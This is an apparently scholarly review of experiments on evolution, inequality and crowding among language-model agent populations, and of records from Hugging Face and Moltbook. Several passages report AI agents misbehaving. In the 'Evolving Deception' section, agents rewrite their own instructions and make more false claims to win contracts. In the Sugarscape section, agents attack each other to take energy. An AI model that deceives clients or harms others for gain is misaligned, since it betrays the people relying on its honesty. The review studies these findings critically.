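Mutation bias is the mutation operator's tendency to change copies in a particular direction, whether or not selection favours that direction. In the neutral runs, the average agent in the last round was only about 2.4 rewrites away from its founder. If the rise in accuracy was due to bias, each rewrite added about 12 points, which is enough to outweigh weak selection.

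Over a long chain of rewrites, such a bias can keep returning programs to structures they have already had. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked language models to mutate a small program that steers an agent around a grid. They did this 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. They then compared the programs' structures by replacing specific actions, directions and conditions with placeholders. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a structure that the chain had already visited. Such a chain produced only about twenty different structures in 300 attempts.

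A conventional operator, which replaces a random part of the program with a random new part, did not converge in this way. The language models tended to converge in all conditions, though the strength of this tendency varied with the model and the wording of the instruction. Gurkan and colleagues compared only the programs' text, so their results don't show how much the programs' behaviour varied.

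Arms races need a continuing supply of new variants. If both sides rely on a language model that keeps producing the same few designs, escalation may stop sooner than one would expect from the costs of attack and defence. Operators can counteract this by keeping an archive of different designs, as Kumar and colleagues did with their Core War programs.

Mutation bias can also produce something that looks like a cycle. Many chains ended up in short loops, such as alternating between two programs, and Gurkan and colleagues cite similar findings for repeated paraphrasing of text. In a large population, different lineages would switch at different times and the effect would mostly cancel out, but it might not if the population descends from one recent ancestor. Running the same mutation operator without selection would show whether the cycle requires competition.

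If selection and bias pull in opposite directions, the average can settle between them. Suppose that selection changes the average of a trait by S in each generation, and that rewriting then closes a share b of the gap to the value z* that the language model tends towards. The average settles at

z̄ = z* + S(1 − b)/b

For example, if each generation rewriting closes 20% of the gap to 400 tokens and selection removes 30 tokens, answer length settles at 280 tokens. If rewriting closes half the gap, it settles at 370. If rewriting closes the whole gap, b is 1 and selection has no lasting effect, because nothing of the parent's trait survives. The formula assumes that S stays constant, but in practice selection weakens as agents become more alike. Even so, the outcome depends on the rewriting model's bias as well as the market's incentives, so a forecaster should measure both.

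A weak bias matters more in a larger population. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) uses neutral drift as a baseline for agents that settle on a shared name, and finds that chance largely determines the name among 8 agents, while a weak bias determines it among 800.

### Cooperation that depends on the model

An earlier experiment is hard to interpret because it had no neutral condition. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives up some of its money and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone becomes richer if everyone gives, but each agent gains by keeping its own money. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued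 for ten generations.

Averaged over five runs per model, cooperation increased across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. Letting donors pay to punish recipients also had opposite effects on the Claude and Gemini agents. The Claude agents rarely punished and ended up richer on average, while the Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

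Runs with the same model also differed, with cooperation taking hold in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their money in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may need to start above some threshold. If so, a forecaster could predict the outcome much better after seeing the first generation. But even if first-generation generosity had no effect, the two least generous runs would be the two failures one time in ten, so five runs are weak evidence for a threshold.

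The experiment meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, but it does not show how much of the change selection caused. In the most successful Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the corresponding GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Mutation bias could therefore have produced at least part of the difference between the models. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out and proposed comparing new agents against a fixed population. All of these models are now old, so the lasting result is that the outcome depended on the model, rather than which company's agents cooperated.

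### Similar inequality with different winners

The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* used live agents and strong selection, but almost no variation arose after the start. Agents from OpenAI and Google played the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside ten classic strategies, and each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. After each of the first four phases, the number of copies of each strategy changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average, rounded to whole agents. Copies were exact, and only one tournament kept adding a new agent, which moved at random.

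The next table shows the six tournaments that began with two agents for each of twelve strategies. The tournament described earlier is listed first. The Gini coefficients are calculated from the published population counts.

| Chance of ending after each round | AI models | Most common strategy at the end | Gini coefficient across strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Older | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6 of 24 agents) | 0.49 |
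| 10% | Newer | Bayesian (7) | 0.40 |
| 10%, with random agents added | Newer | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4 each) | 0.40 |
| 25% | Older | Tit for Tat (3) | 0.08 |
| 25% | Newer | None (2 each) | 0 |
| 75% | Newer | Gemini (16) | 0.86 |

Inequality was similar in tournaments with the same chance of ending, even when the leading strategy changed. Someone who had seen only the first tournament could have forecast the second's inequality fairly well, but would probably have named the wrong winner. The Bayesian strategy, which estimates its opponent's type, had only three agents in the first tournament and led the second. We would expect this if inequality is more predictable than winners, but each tournament ran only once, and the same ten classic strategies took part in all six.

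Inequality neither rose nor fell steadily as the chance of a match ending increased. When matches were likely to end after one round, cooperating was no longer beneficial. The Gemini agents adjusted and cooperated only 2% of the time, while the OpenAI agents cooperated 96% of the time and died out. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to know how each model responds to short matches, and would have had little warning from the tournaments where the chance of ending was 10% or 25%.

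The apparent stability at 25% is partly due to rounding. A strategy with two agents gains a third agent only if its score is at least 12% above average, and loses one only if its score is more than 13% below. A strategy that always stayed 10% above average would therefore remain at 2 agents forever, whereas without rounding it would grow to 4.3 over the four updates. In a small population, rounding can hide weak selection that would eventually change the mix of strategies in a large market.

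*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates a much larger population of 512 users over 2,000 generations, which is possible because the language models take no part in the selection process. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini first wrote thousands of strategies as computer programs, some for users who care about the group and some for selfish users. Simulated users then played three games in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy peers who scored higher. They copied a peer's choice of model and attitude, then drew a new program from the matching set, so inheritance was only partial. Occasional random switches added variation.

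The study repeated each combination of game and group size 100 times. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare | Most common model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini (44%) |
| Avoiding a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT (47%) |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini (84%) |
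| Public good | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT (73%) |
| Avoiding a disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT (87%) |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude (47%) |

In all three games, large groups ended up mostly selfish and much worse off, but the most common model changed with the game and the group size. Gemini had 84% of users when four people shared a resource and only 19% when 64 did. At least within this family of models and games, we can therefore forecast the decline in welfare more safely than which model will lead the market. The result depended on the strength of selection, but larger groups remained riskier at every strength tested.

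Individual runs also varied more in which users were ahead than in total welfare. In the disaster game with groups of four, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for the share of selfish Claude users and less than half a point for welfare. If these errors describe the variation across the 100 runs, single runs typically differ from the average by about 20 points in that share but by less than 5 in welfare.

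The study attributes the large share of collective users in small groups to group selection, since groups made up entirely of collective users do well. But this share is less impressive compared with what would be expected without selection. Random switches between the two attitudes are equally likely in both directions, so half the users would be collective on average. In the public goods game the share was 40%, so selection worked against collective users, though less strongly than in large groups. Selection favoured them only with the shared resource, where their share was 56%, not far above half.

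### Selection calculated from payoffs

Researchers can also let agents play in pairs, record the payoffs and calculate what selection would do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, did this for agents that play by submitting computer programs, each of which can read its opponent's code before choosing a move. The agents all ran on the model Kimi-K2, but each had one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so with deception where it helps. Agents played ten runs for each pair of goals and could rewrite their programs between rounds.

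The researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every mixed starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations made up entirely of honest agents or entirely of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mix determined the outcome. Neither game produced a cycle. The study used agents that really differed, but it calculated heredity and selection with the equation rather than copying or removing any agents.

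The calculation takes little compute and can cover any starting mix, but errors in the payoffs carry over into the forecast. A type is stable if its members earn more against each other than a rare newcomer earns against them. Suppose the members average 2.9 and the newcomer 2.8, each with a standard error of 0.1. There is then roughly a 24% chance that the newcomer has the higher true average, which would reverse the forecast. Researchers can estimate this risk by repeatedly resampling the runs and re-solving the equation. The calculation also treats each type's payoffs as fixed, although real agents could keep rewriting their programs as the population changes.

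The matches come closer to an arms race than any of the evolving populations do. A language-model judge classified only 10% of revisions as independent of the opponent's previous program. In the Coin Game, programs became more complex for most of the ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, because agents found that simple reciprocal strategies worked well. Responding to an opponent therefore does not always lead to escalation. A time-shift test could check whether the later programs were better, since more complex code is not necessarily better.

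### Agents that revise their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) removed selection between agents. Two agents, each with a private description of its real abilities, bid for a contract, and a client chose between them using only what they said. An agent then reflected on the session and rewrote its own instructions. The experiment covered 50 scenarios and six models, with three runs per model.

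After revision, agents built on all six models made false claims in a larger share of their turns, even when their instructions did not mention deception. For example, the share rose from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% for Grok-4. If each model were equally likely to move up or down, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Win rates also rose, from 2–10% to 20–48%. The models agree more broadly here than in any of the other experiments, although GPT-4o acted as both the client and the judge of deception in every case.

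The data offer little support for either part of Ying and colleagues' claim that deception emerges spontaneously and is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Before any revision, agents already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so deception became denser but did not newly emerge. To show that it is evolutionarily stable, the researchers would have to test whether a few honest agents can spread in a population of deceptive ones, but no agent in the experiment left copies. Each agent also revised its instructions only once, so we cannot tell whether deception would keep increasing, level off or decline.

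When told to look for truthful strategies, Gemini agents won every contract, although false claims still appeared in about 40% of turns. Strategies developed under instructions to deceive did better in nine new scenarios. Qwen's won all nine, while its honesty-guided strategy won 67%. If each strategy faced each scenario once, that is nine wins against six, and chance would produce a gap that large about 20% of the time.

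In the Price equation's terms, all the change in this experiment comes from transmission. Copying the winning bidders as well would add selection, which would favour more deception as long as clients failed to detect it. The client in the experiment never learned, but if real clients started checking claims or sharing reviews, the same revision process could favour honesty. The result is therefore a better guide to markets with inattentive customers than to markets in general.

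### What the designs can test

These experiments provide more evidence about stratification than about cycles or arms races. The tournaments and the donor game could have produced cycles, but the tournaments lasted only five phases and the donor game only ten generations. Several Gemini populations in the donor game became more cooperative and then collapsed, which could be the start of a cycle or a single failure. None of the experiments had two separate populations that selected each other's variants, so none could test for an arms race.

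| Study | Variation | Heredity | Selection | What selection acted on | Did the aggregate result recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Rewritten prompts | One parent's prompt | Bankruptcy and copying of profitable agents | Live agents | Yes, across ten runs per market with one model |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Newly written strategies | Advice from all survivors | Survival of the richer half | Live agents | Not across models, and only partly across runs |
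| *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* | Mostly fixed at the start | Exact copies | Copying according to score | Live agents | Similar inequality under similar rules, but one run each |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Three models and two attitudes | Model and attitude, but not the program | Copying of better-paid peers | Programs written in advance | Large groups did badly in all three games |
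| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Three goals | Assumed | Assumed | A table of payoffs | Not across the two games, and only one model |
| Ying and colleagues | Self-revision | Revised instructions | None | Nothing, although the agents were live | Yes, across six models after one revision |

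## Experiments on inequality and crowding among language-model agents without selection

Hierarchies and swings can appear in a population even when nobody copies or removes agents. The equally skilled agents with random gains became very unequal, and so did the songs in Music Lab, although neither passed anything on to offspring. Several research teams have looked for such patterns among language-model agents. If a pattern appears among these agents without inheritance and selection, finding it in another population is no evidence that the population evolved.

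A claim that evolution caused a pattern therefore needs another baseline besides the neutral model, because the neutral model still includes copying. Researchers can run the same agents under the same rules for the same time without copying or removing any. Suppose the Gini coefficient of earnings starts at 0.20 in two marketplaces and rises to 0.50 in one that copies its best agents and to 0.45 in one that keeps its original agents. If the effects add up, copying and selection account for 0.05 of the 0.30 rise, or one sixth.

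### Authority in a simulated village

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, test a theory by the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong. He described rural society as circles around each person, with cooperation and obligation weakening from close kin to acquaintances to strangers. Ji and colleagues ask whether language-model agents develop such an order, including unequal authority, when nobody tells them about the theory.

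Each run has 18 agents and lasts 30 rounds. Two families have six members each, and the other six agents have no family. In every round, agents form communities based on how close they feel to each other and discuss who should produce which of three goods. An agent can propose work plans to up to three others, but each agent decides how to divide its own time. Each community then pools its output and shares it out.

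The measure of rank is "decision authority", which is close to 1 if other agents' final work plans match what an agent proposed to them and close to 0 if they differ widely. Authority was unequal throughout the 30 rounds. The best predictor of an agent's authority was the number of other agents it made proposals to. Including this number raised the share of variation that the statistical model explained from about 10% to 70%. The relationship is partly true by definition, because an agent that proposes nothing to others is assigned an authority of 0.

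Ji and colleagues call the resulting authority durable, but their data support this only for the overall distribution of authority. An agent's past authority did not significantly predict its later authority, whether or not the analysis controlled for proposals. If ranks change this freely, the village would be unequal but not stratified. They ran each setting five times but did not test whether the same agents led in every run, so the study can't be used to forecast which agents will lead.

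Differences in wellbeing are easier to trace to the rules. An agent's utility depends on whichever good it has least of relative to its preferences, and the community shares out each good in proportion to those preferences. For example, if members' preferences for a good add up to 6 and the community produces 12 units, each member receives 2 units per unit of preference. Everyone in a community therefore gets the same utility from a round's output, and apart from leftovers, utility can differ only between communities. When two families started with identical skills, one still ended up with an average utility of 51.0 and the other with 42.4. The gap must come largely from who worked with whom, which the researchers influenced by giving family members closer ties from the start.

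The results also depend on the prompts, which made the agents judge each other's behaviour emotionally and morally. Without these judgements, average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Ji and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-4o-mini, but several of the figures they published for it match DeepSeek's to three decimal places. Separate runs are very unlikely to produce such matches, so the two models' agreement should not count as independent support.

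### Crowding over a limited resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studies seven agents that share a resource, such as charging slots for electric cars. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. The resource can serve C agents at once, with C between 1 and 6. Johnson measures overload as the share of rounds in which more than C agents try to use it.

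The agents run on language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which are tiny by current standards. A model reads the numbers of users in recent rounds and forecasts the next number. Each agent also has a disposition between 0 and 1 that determines how far it follows this forecast or does the opposite. Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

- **Level 1:** identical agents that each try with a fixed probability of C/7
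- **Level 2:** identical models whose agents adjust their dispositions after wins and losses
- **Level 3:** different models without learning
- **Level 4:** different models with learning
- **Level 5:** different models with learning, whose agents also form groups with others of similar disposition

The chance of overload at levels 1 and 2 can be calculated without simulation, but the other levels require it. For example, if the resource can serve two agents, each of the seven level 1 agents tries to use it with probability 2/7. The chance that nobody tries is (5/7)⁷, or 9.5%. The chance that exactly one agent tries is 26.6%, and the chance that exactly two try is 31.9%. That leaves a 32% chance that three or more try, which overloads the resource.

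A similar calculation shows why groups matter. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one lone agent. In an idealised version, exactly one group tries in each round and the lone agent tries in half of the rounds, so demand is always 3 or 4.

| Capacity | Overload with independent agents (level 1) | Overload with two opposed groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 100% |
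| 2 | 32% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 0% |
| 6 | 34% | 0% |

The simulations were noisier but followed this pattern. With a capacity of 1, level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. When there was capacity for more than about 60% of the agents, overload at levels 4 and 5 was close to zero. The advantage reversed when capacity was about half the population, including with 11 and 15 agents. A forecaster who knows the capacity, the number of agents and the likely group sizes can therefore predict quite a lot about overload without knowing which agents will be in which group.

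Johnson recommends cheap, identical agents when the resource is scarce. But the level 1 agents do well partly because their designer has already worked out how often they should try. If they tried half the time, they would overload a resource with capacity 2 in 77% of rounds. The levels also differ in diversity, learning and grouping, which are not quite the same as intelligence. Johnson does cite a companion study in which larger commercial models did worse than small ones in the same game.

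Agents in the experiment also had unequal success. At capacity 1, level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time. An agent wins by using the resource when there is room or by holding back when there is an overload. Since there was room in only 8.5% of rounds, at least nine in ten of these wins came from holding back. These agents scored highly but rarely got to use the resource, so their scores would poorly predict which cars get charged.

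Johnson added a separate program to assign agents to groups based on loyalty and similarity. With 15 agents, this program reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population, but increased it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%. It is still unknown whether agents would form such groups without it.

The El Farol Bar problem is named after a bar in Santa Fe that is only enjoyable when it isn't too full. In classic simulations, each person predicts attendance from past weeks and goes if they expect the bar to be less than 60% full. Attendance then swings around 60%, without anyone being copied or removed. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents running on GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could move and talk to others nearby. Their prompts did not tell them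 to visit the bar, but those inside learned whether it was crowded, meaning it held 12 or more agents.

In all ten runs, the number of agents in the bar rose to the threshold and then settled slightly above it. The total was therefore fairly predictable, although individual agents behaved differently from one another. Some stayed outside to the end, and in one run a single agent repeatedly left to make room for the others. Average attendance makes the outcome look better than it is, because a bar that always holds 13 agents exceeds the highest comfortable number by only two but is overloaded all the time by Johnson's measure.

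Takata and colleagues explain the stable total by how agents responded to crowding. Inside the bar, "stay" fell from 76.5% to 42.4% of actions when the bar became crowded. Outside, it rose from 39.0% to 81.2%, which they interpret as waiting for space. But agents outside received no direct information about crowding, and those still outside when the bar filled up may mostly have been agents that had tended to stay put all along. The share outside could therefore have risen because of which agents remained there, even if no agent changed its behaviour.

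### Agreement on a convention

Groups of agents can also come to share a behaviour without any agent being replaced. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published an experiment on this in *Science Advances* in 2025 and defended it the same year in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. The experiment repeatedly paired agents at random, and both chose from a list of arbitrary names. The prompt, reproduced in Barrie and Törnberg's *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), offers 100 points for choosing the same name and deducts 50 for choosing different ones. Each agent saw only its own past rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger population.

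The populations agreed on a single name. Some names won more often than others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and its strength and direction differed between models. A forecaster can therefore predict that a convention will form and, after enough runs with the same model, how likely each name is to win. The winner of a particular run remains uncertain unless the bias is very strong. Tanaka's comparison of 8 and 800 agents showed that population size also affects how much chance determines the name.

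Small groups of agents committed to another name could also overturn an established convention. In populations running on Llama 3.1 70B, the bias was so strong that agents sometimes abandoned the less favored name without a committed group. A forecast of whether a population will keep its convention should therefore depend on which convention it has.

All the original agents are still there in this process and have only changed what they say, but someone who saw only how often agents used each name could mistake it for one type of agent taking over the population. One could treat the names as the things that are copied, as with downloads in Music Lab, but that would be a claim about the evolution of names and would not show that the agents evolved.

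### Reproduction without inherited differences

Agents do have offspring in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a well-known artificial society from 1996, and described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). The agents search a grid for energy, which they lose whether they move or stand still. An agent dies when its energy runs out and can reproduce when it has 150 units. In some experiments, agents could also share energy or kill others to take theirs.

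When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being instructed to, and their number grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths. This alone is not evolution by natural selection, because all agents in a run used the same model and standing instructions, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no trait that differed between parents and was passed on. Agents did vary in how much energy they saved before reproducing. Researchers could test whether this was heritable by checking whether the offspring of agents that saved more also saved more. They would have to compare families in similar locations, because parents and offspring often live near the same energy sources.

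The variance of the agents' energy at reproduction nevertheless grew with the 1.8th power of its mean, so a mean twice as large came with about 3.5 times the variance. Masumori and Ikegami compare this with Taylor's law, a similar relationship in animal populations. The relationship appeared without any demonstrated inheritance of differences, so finding it in a market of AI agents would not show that the market had evolved.

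The researchers also placed two agents with little energy next to each other, with no more energy available to collect. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents that they were players in a simulation game, the rate fell to 17%. The published percentages and standard deviations imply six trials per setting, so attacks fell from five to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If the effect is real, a forecast of conflict would depend heavily on how operators describe the situation to their agents.

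### Whether the agents have anything at stake

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) raise a more general objection to such experiments. A language model learns to predict text, and the interactions it predicts have no consequences for it. Downes and colleagues argue that cooperation, punishment and bargaining exist only among parties that could gain by acting against the group. A model with nothing at stake can reproduce the appearance of these behaviors without the conflict of interest behind them. They exempt conventions and the spread of opinions from this objection, since these need only local copying and adjustment.

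Their own experiment gives this argument limited support. Groups of four agents drew materials from a shared stock for eight periods. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 per period and went bankrupt if the reserve ran out. To survive, an agent had to draw an average of at least 13.75 units per period, and it could draw up to 36. Even so, between 22% and 32% of agents went bankrupt, depending on the model. In a questionnaire after the game, no agent planned to take the maximum regardless of what the others did, whereas human experiments typically find a minority of people who exploit the group.

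However, Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment mistakenly contained no conflict between individual and group interests. Agents always received what they asked for, and the stock could never run out permanently, so taking more harmed nobody. The absence of exploiters is therefore uninformative. The bankruptcies are more revealing because they suggest that agents followed the story of scarcity in their prompts instead of the actual rules. The persistent reserve changed the plans of agents running on Llama and Nova but had no clear effect on those of Claude agents.

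The objection is most serious for populations without selection, because any conflict there has to come from the agents' own behaviour. If operators delete agents that lose money and copy those that make money, agents that take more can spread whether or not they care about the outcome. The village and the energy simulation may therefore be poor guides to how conflict develops once selection starts, and it could be more or less severe than they suggest.

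The experiments are more informative about outcomes that don't depend on motives. Seven cars that arrive at two charging slots cause an overload even if none of them has an interest in charging. Downes and colleagues are also mainly concerned with simulations of people. A forecast of AI agents is about the behaviour of language models themselves, so it depends on whether agents that have real accounts and face lasting consequences behave as they do in a short game.

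### Whether the patterns come from training text

Language models' training data describes many of these games, so the models may be repeating published results. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the convention experiment. Most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that all the players would converge. They conclude that the observed agreement looks the same as agreement produced by models repeating their training data. They also note that a rule in the simulation's code makes agents keep the last name that matched, which favours agreement from the start.

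Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that every model they asked believed it was playing with a single partner. If agents had stuck with their first success, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would not have agreed. They add that recall does not explain how small minorities overturn a convention. The reply is strongest on collective bias, because one cannot tell from the literature on coordination games which of several arbitrary names should win. It is weaker on agreement itself, because the matching rule helps produce agreement even in simulations without language models.

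Training text clearly affected behaviour in the bar. When Takata and colleagues changed only the word "bar" to "library", agents no longer gathered in groups before going in. Johnson's design is less exposed to this problem because his models saw only sequences of digits, with no story about cars or scarcity.

A pattern that comes from training text can still be a good basis for a forecast if the population uses the same models in a similar setting. Extrapolating to new models, or to a marketplace with the same rules worded differently, is less safe. Before relying on such a forecast, researchers should repeat the experiment with several model families, change the names and the story, and include a game whose payoffs reward the opposite of the familiar result.

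## Records of models and automated agents in use

Millions of AI models and automated agents are already in use outside experiments, often with real money or attention at stake. Records of their behavior cover far larger populations than the laboratory studies, but each record covers a single history. Researchers cannot rerun the market for AI models to see how often the same family comes out ahead, so it is much harder to tell whether an outcome was likely or due to chance. Throughout, people also choose which models to build on, how to instruct an agent and which rules a market follows, and they may change their minds once they see the results. Records are most informative when they contain thousands of similar events, such as auctions, or when a rule changes on a known date for only some participants.

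### Model families on Hugging Face

Developers who share a model on Hugging Face often name the existing model they started from, so researchers can draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models in this way. A developer can produce a child model by fine-tuning, which trains the parent further on new data, or by quantisation, which shrinks the parent by storing its weights less precisely. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 5 are fine-tuned and 13 are quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants.

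To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of models on Hugging Face (short descriptions that include the licence, languages and task). Models from the same family had more similar metadata than models chosen at random. But fine-tuned siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, so the changes must have a common direction. For example, if a parent has ten traits and each child changes two at random, each child shares eight traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 6.4 on average. If both children instead change the same two traits in the same way, they share all ten with each other and still only eight with the parent.

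That direction is fairly clear for several traits:

- **Licences** changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, usually from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones.
- **Tasks** changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of these changes fit a single ordering that starts with basic processing of text or speech.
- **Languages** tended to narrow from many to English alone.
- **Documentation** became about half as long from parent to child, and about 30% of derived models had documentation that described itself as automatically generated.

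Laufer and colleagues also found an ordering of the 20 most common licences that fits the main direction of change in 132 of 140 pairs (94%). They compare this with the roughly 50% they would expect if changes were random. That baseline is too low, because the best ordering of 20 licences would fit more than 70% of pairs even if every direction were random. The result is still well above chance, so a forecaster could predict the direction of a licence change fairly well, although most child models keep their parent's licence.

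None of this shows selection. A difference between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, and selection would require models with permissive licences to have more descendants than others. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drift towards English reflects market pressure, but it could also arise because a developer who adapts a multilingual model for one English task lists only English.

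Metadata are also an imperfect substitute for genes. A fine-tuned model can keep nearly all of its parent's abilities while its description changes completely, and two sibling models can look alike because the same software generated their documentation. The mutation rates therefore measure changes in how developers describe their models, which may differ greatly from changes in what the models do.

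The ten largest families grew along S-curves, slowly at first, then rapidly, before levelling off. A fast-growing family will probably slow down eventually, but its final size is hard to predict early on. Suppose two families follow logistic S-curves with the same initial growth rate, and one will level off at 1,000 members and the other at 10,000. When each has 50 members, the first is growing only 4.5% more slowly than the second. The ten families could also be identified as the largest only in hindsight.

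The number of descendants can be a poor guide to how much models are used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models derived by supervised fine-tuning and 16% to models with continued pretraining, but only 4% to quantised models, the most common kind of child in the Granite example. A forecast of which family will be most successful should therefore specify whether success means descendants or downloads.

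### New designs for neural networks

In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) argues that neural network designs, such as the Transformer behind today's language models, follow the same statistical laws as living things. According to Spiro, these laws do not depend on the mechanism of selection. If this were true, forecasters could apply results from biology to AI without knowing who selects which designs.

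Part of the evidence is a list of 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024. A logistic curve that levels off at about 142 designs fits their running total with an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit. A high R² is easy to get here, because a running total can only rise and many smooth curves fit it well. If 125 designs had appeared at random over the 13 years at a constant average rate, a straight line would typically fit the running total with an R² of about 0.99.

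The actual rate was probably not constant, since it peaked at 16 new designs in 2017 and 19 in 2021. But a logistic curve can have many causes, so the good fit doesn't show that evolution is one of them. The ceiling is even more doubtful, because it leaves room for only 17 more designs, fewer than appeared in 2021 alone. The apparent slowdown could also come from the list itself, if new designs take a few years to become well known.

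Spiro also lists 14 traits that different research groups invented three to five times, such as attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Separately evolved populations of bacteria and digital organisms also reached some of the same outcomes, but research groups can read each other's papers, so their inventions may not be independent. Spiro acknowledges this problem and calls the counts upper bounds. Under a stricter definition that requires different fields and no shared authors, attention still has four separate origins.

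Repeated invention does not require evolution either. Suppose that 20 research groups, about the number Spiro assumes, each have a 10% chance of independently inventing any given useful idea. Out of 45 ideas, we would expect 14 to be invented three to five times, without any heredity or selection. To show that evolution explains the pattern better, we would also need to know how many traits researchers invented only once or twice, and the list excludes those by design.

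The remaining evidence comes from 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or changed one component of a network. In the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, performance fell in 68%, barely changed in 19% and improved in 13%. Spiro compares this with eight organisms in which 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial. He concludes that directed search makes improvements more common but leaves the overall shape of the distribution of effects unchanged.

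The high share of improvements depends on how the data were coded. Spiro coded 140 experiments by hand and had a language model, Claude Sonnet, extract the other 795. None of the hand-coded changes improved performance, compared with 15.3% of those that Claude extracted. Spiro attributes this difference to the kinds of experiment in each set, since the hand-coded set contained only removals of components, while Claude also found substitutions. But the 13% share of improvements comes from removals alone. If all 140 hand-coded experiments are among the 568 removals, about 74 of the other 428, or 17%, improved performance, so the two methods gave different results even for removals.

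One possible reason is a reversed sign. The published formula counts any increase in a measurement as an improvement, so a worse error rate counts as better unless someone corrects for it. Checking a random sample of Claude's entries by hand would show whether this happened.

The match in shape is also weaker than Spiro suggests. For six of the eight organisms, he generated artificial data from published summaries, and he rescaled all the distributions to the same average and spread before comparing them. He writes that a key shape parameter falls within the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but his estimate is 0.65. He also notes that deliberate changes to ordinary software produce a similar pattern, with many harmful effects and a few very large ones. The similarity may therefore reflect how complex machines respond to damage, whether or not they evolved.

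### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network, launched in January 2026, on which AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments up to 8 February, excluding posts repeated verbatim more than 1,000 times. In the platform's first days, the number of daily active agents rose from 19 to over 23,000. Another increase by the same factor would have brought the daily number to about 28 million, so early growth was a poor basis for forecasting the platform's later size.

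Attention was extremely concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes over 12 days, compared with 0.601 for posts. A coefficient of 0.992 would result if 0.8% of accounts shared all the upvotes equally. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for activity and finds that 85.1% of posts were in the ten largest communities.

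Other kinds of attention were more evenly spread. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. If the top 10% receive half, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.8. A forecast that "attention will be concentrated" would have been right on every measure, but a numerical forecast that did not specify the kind of attention could have been far off.

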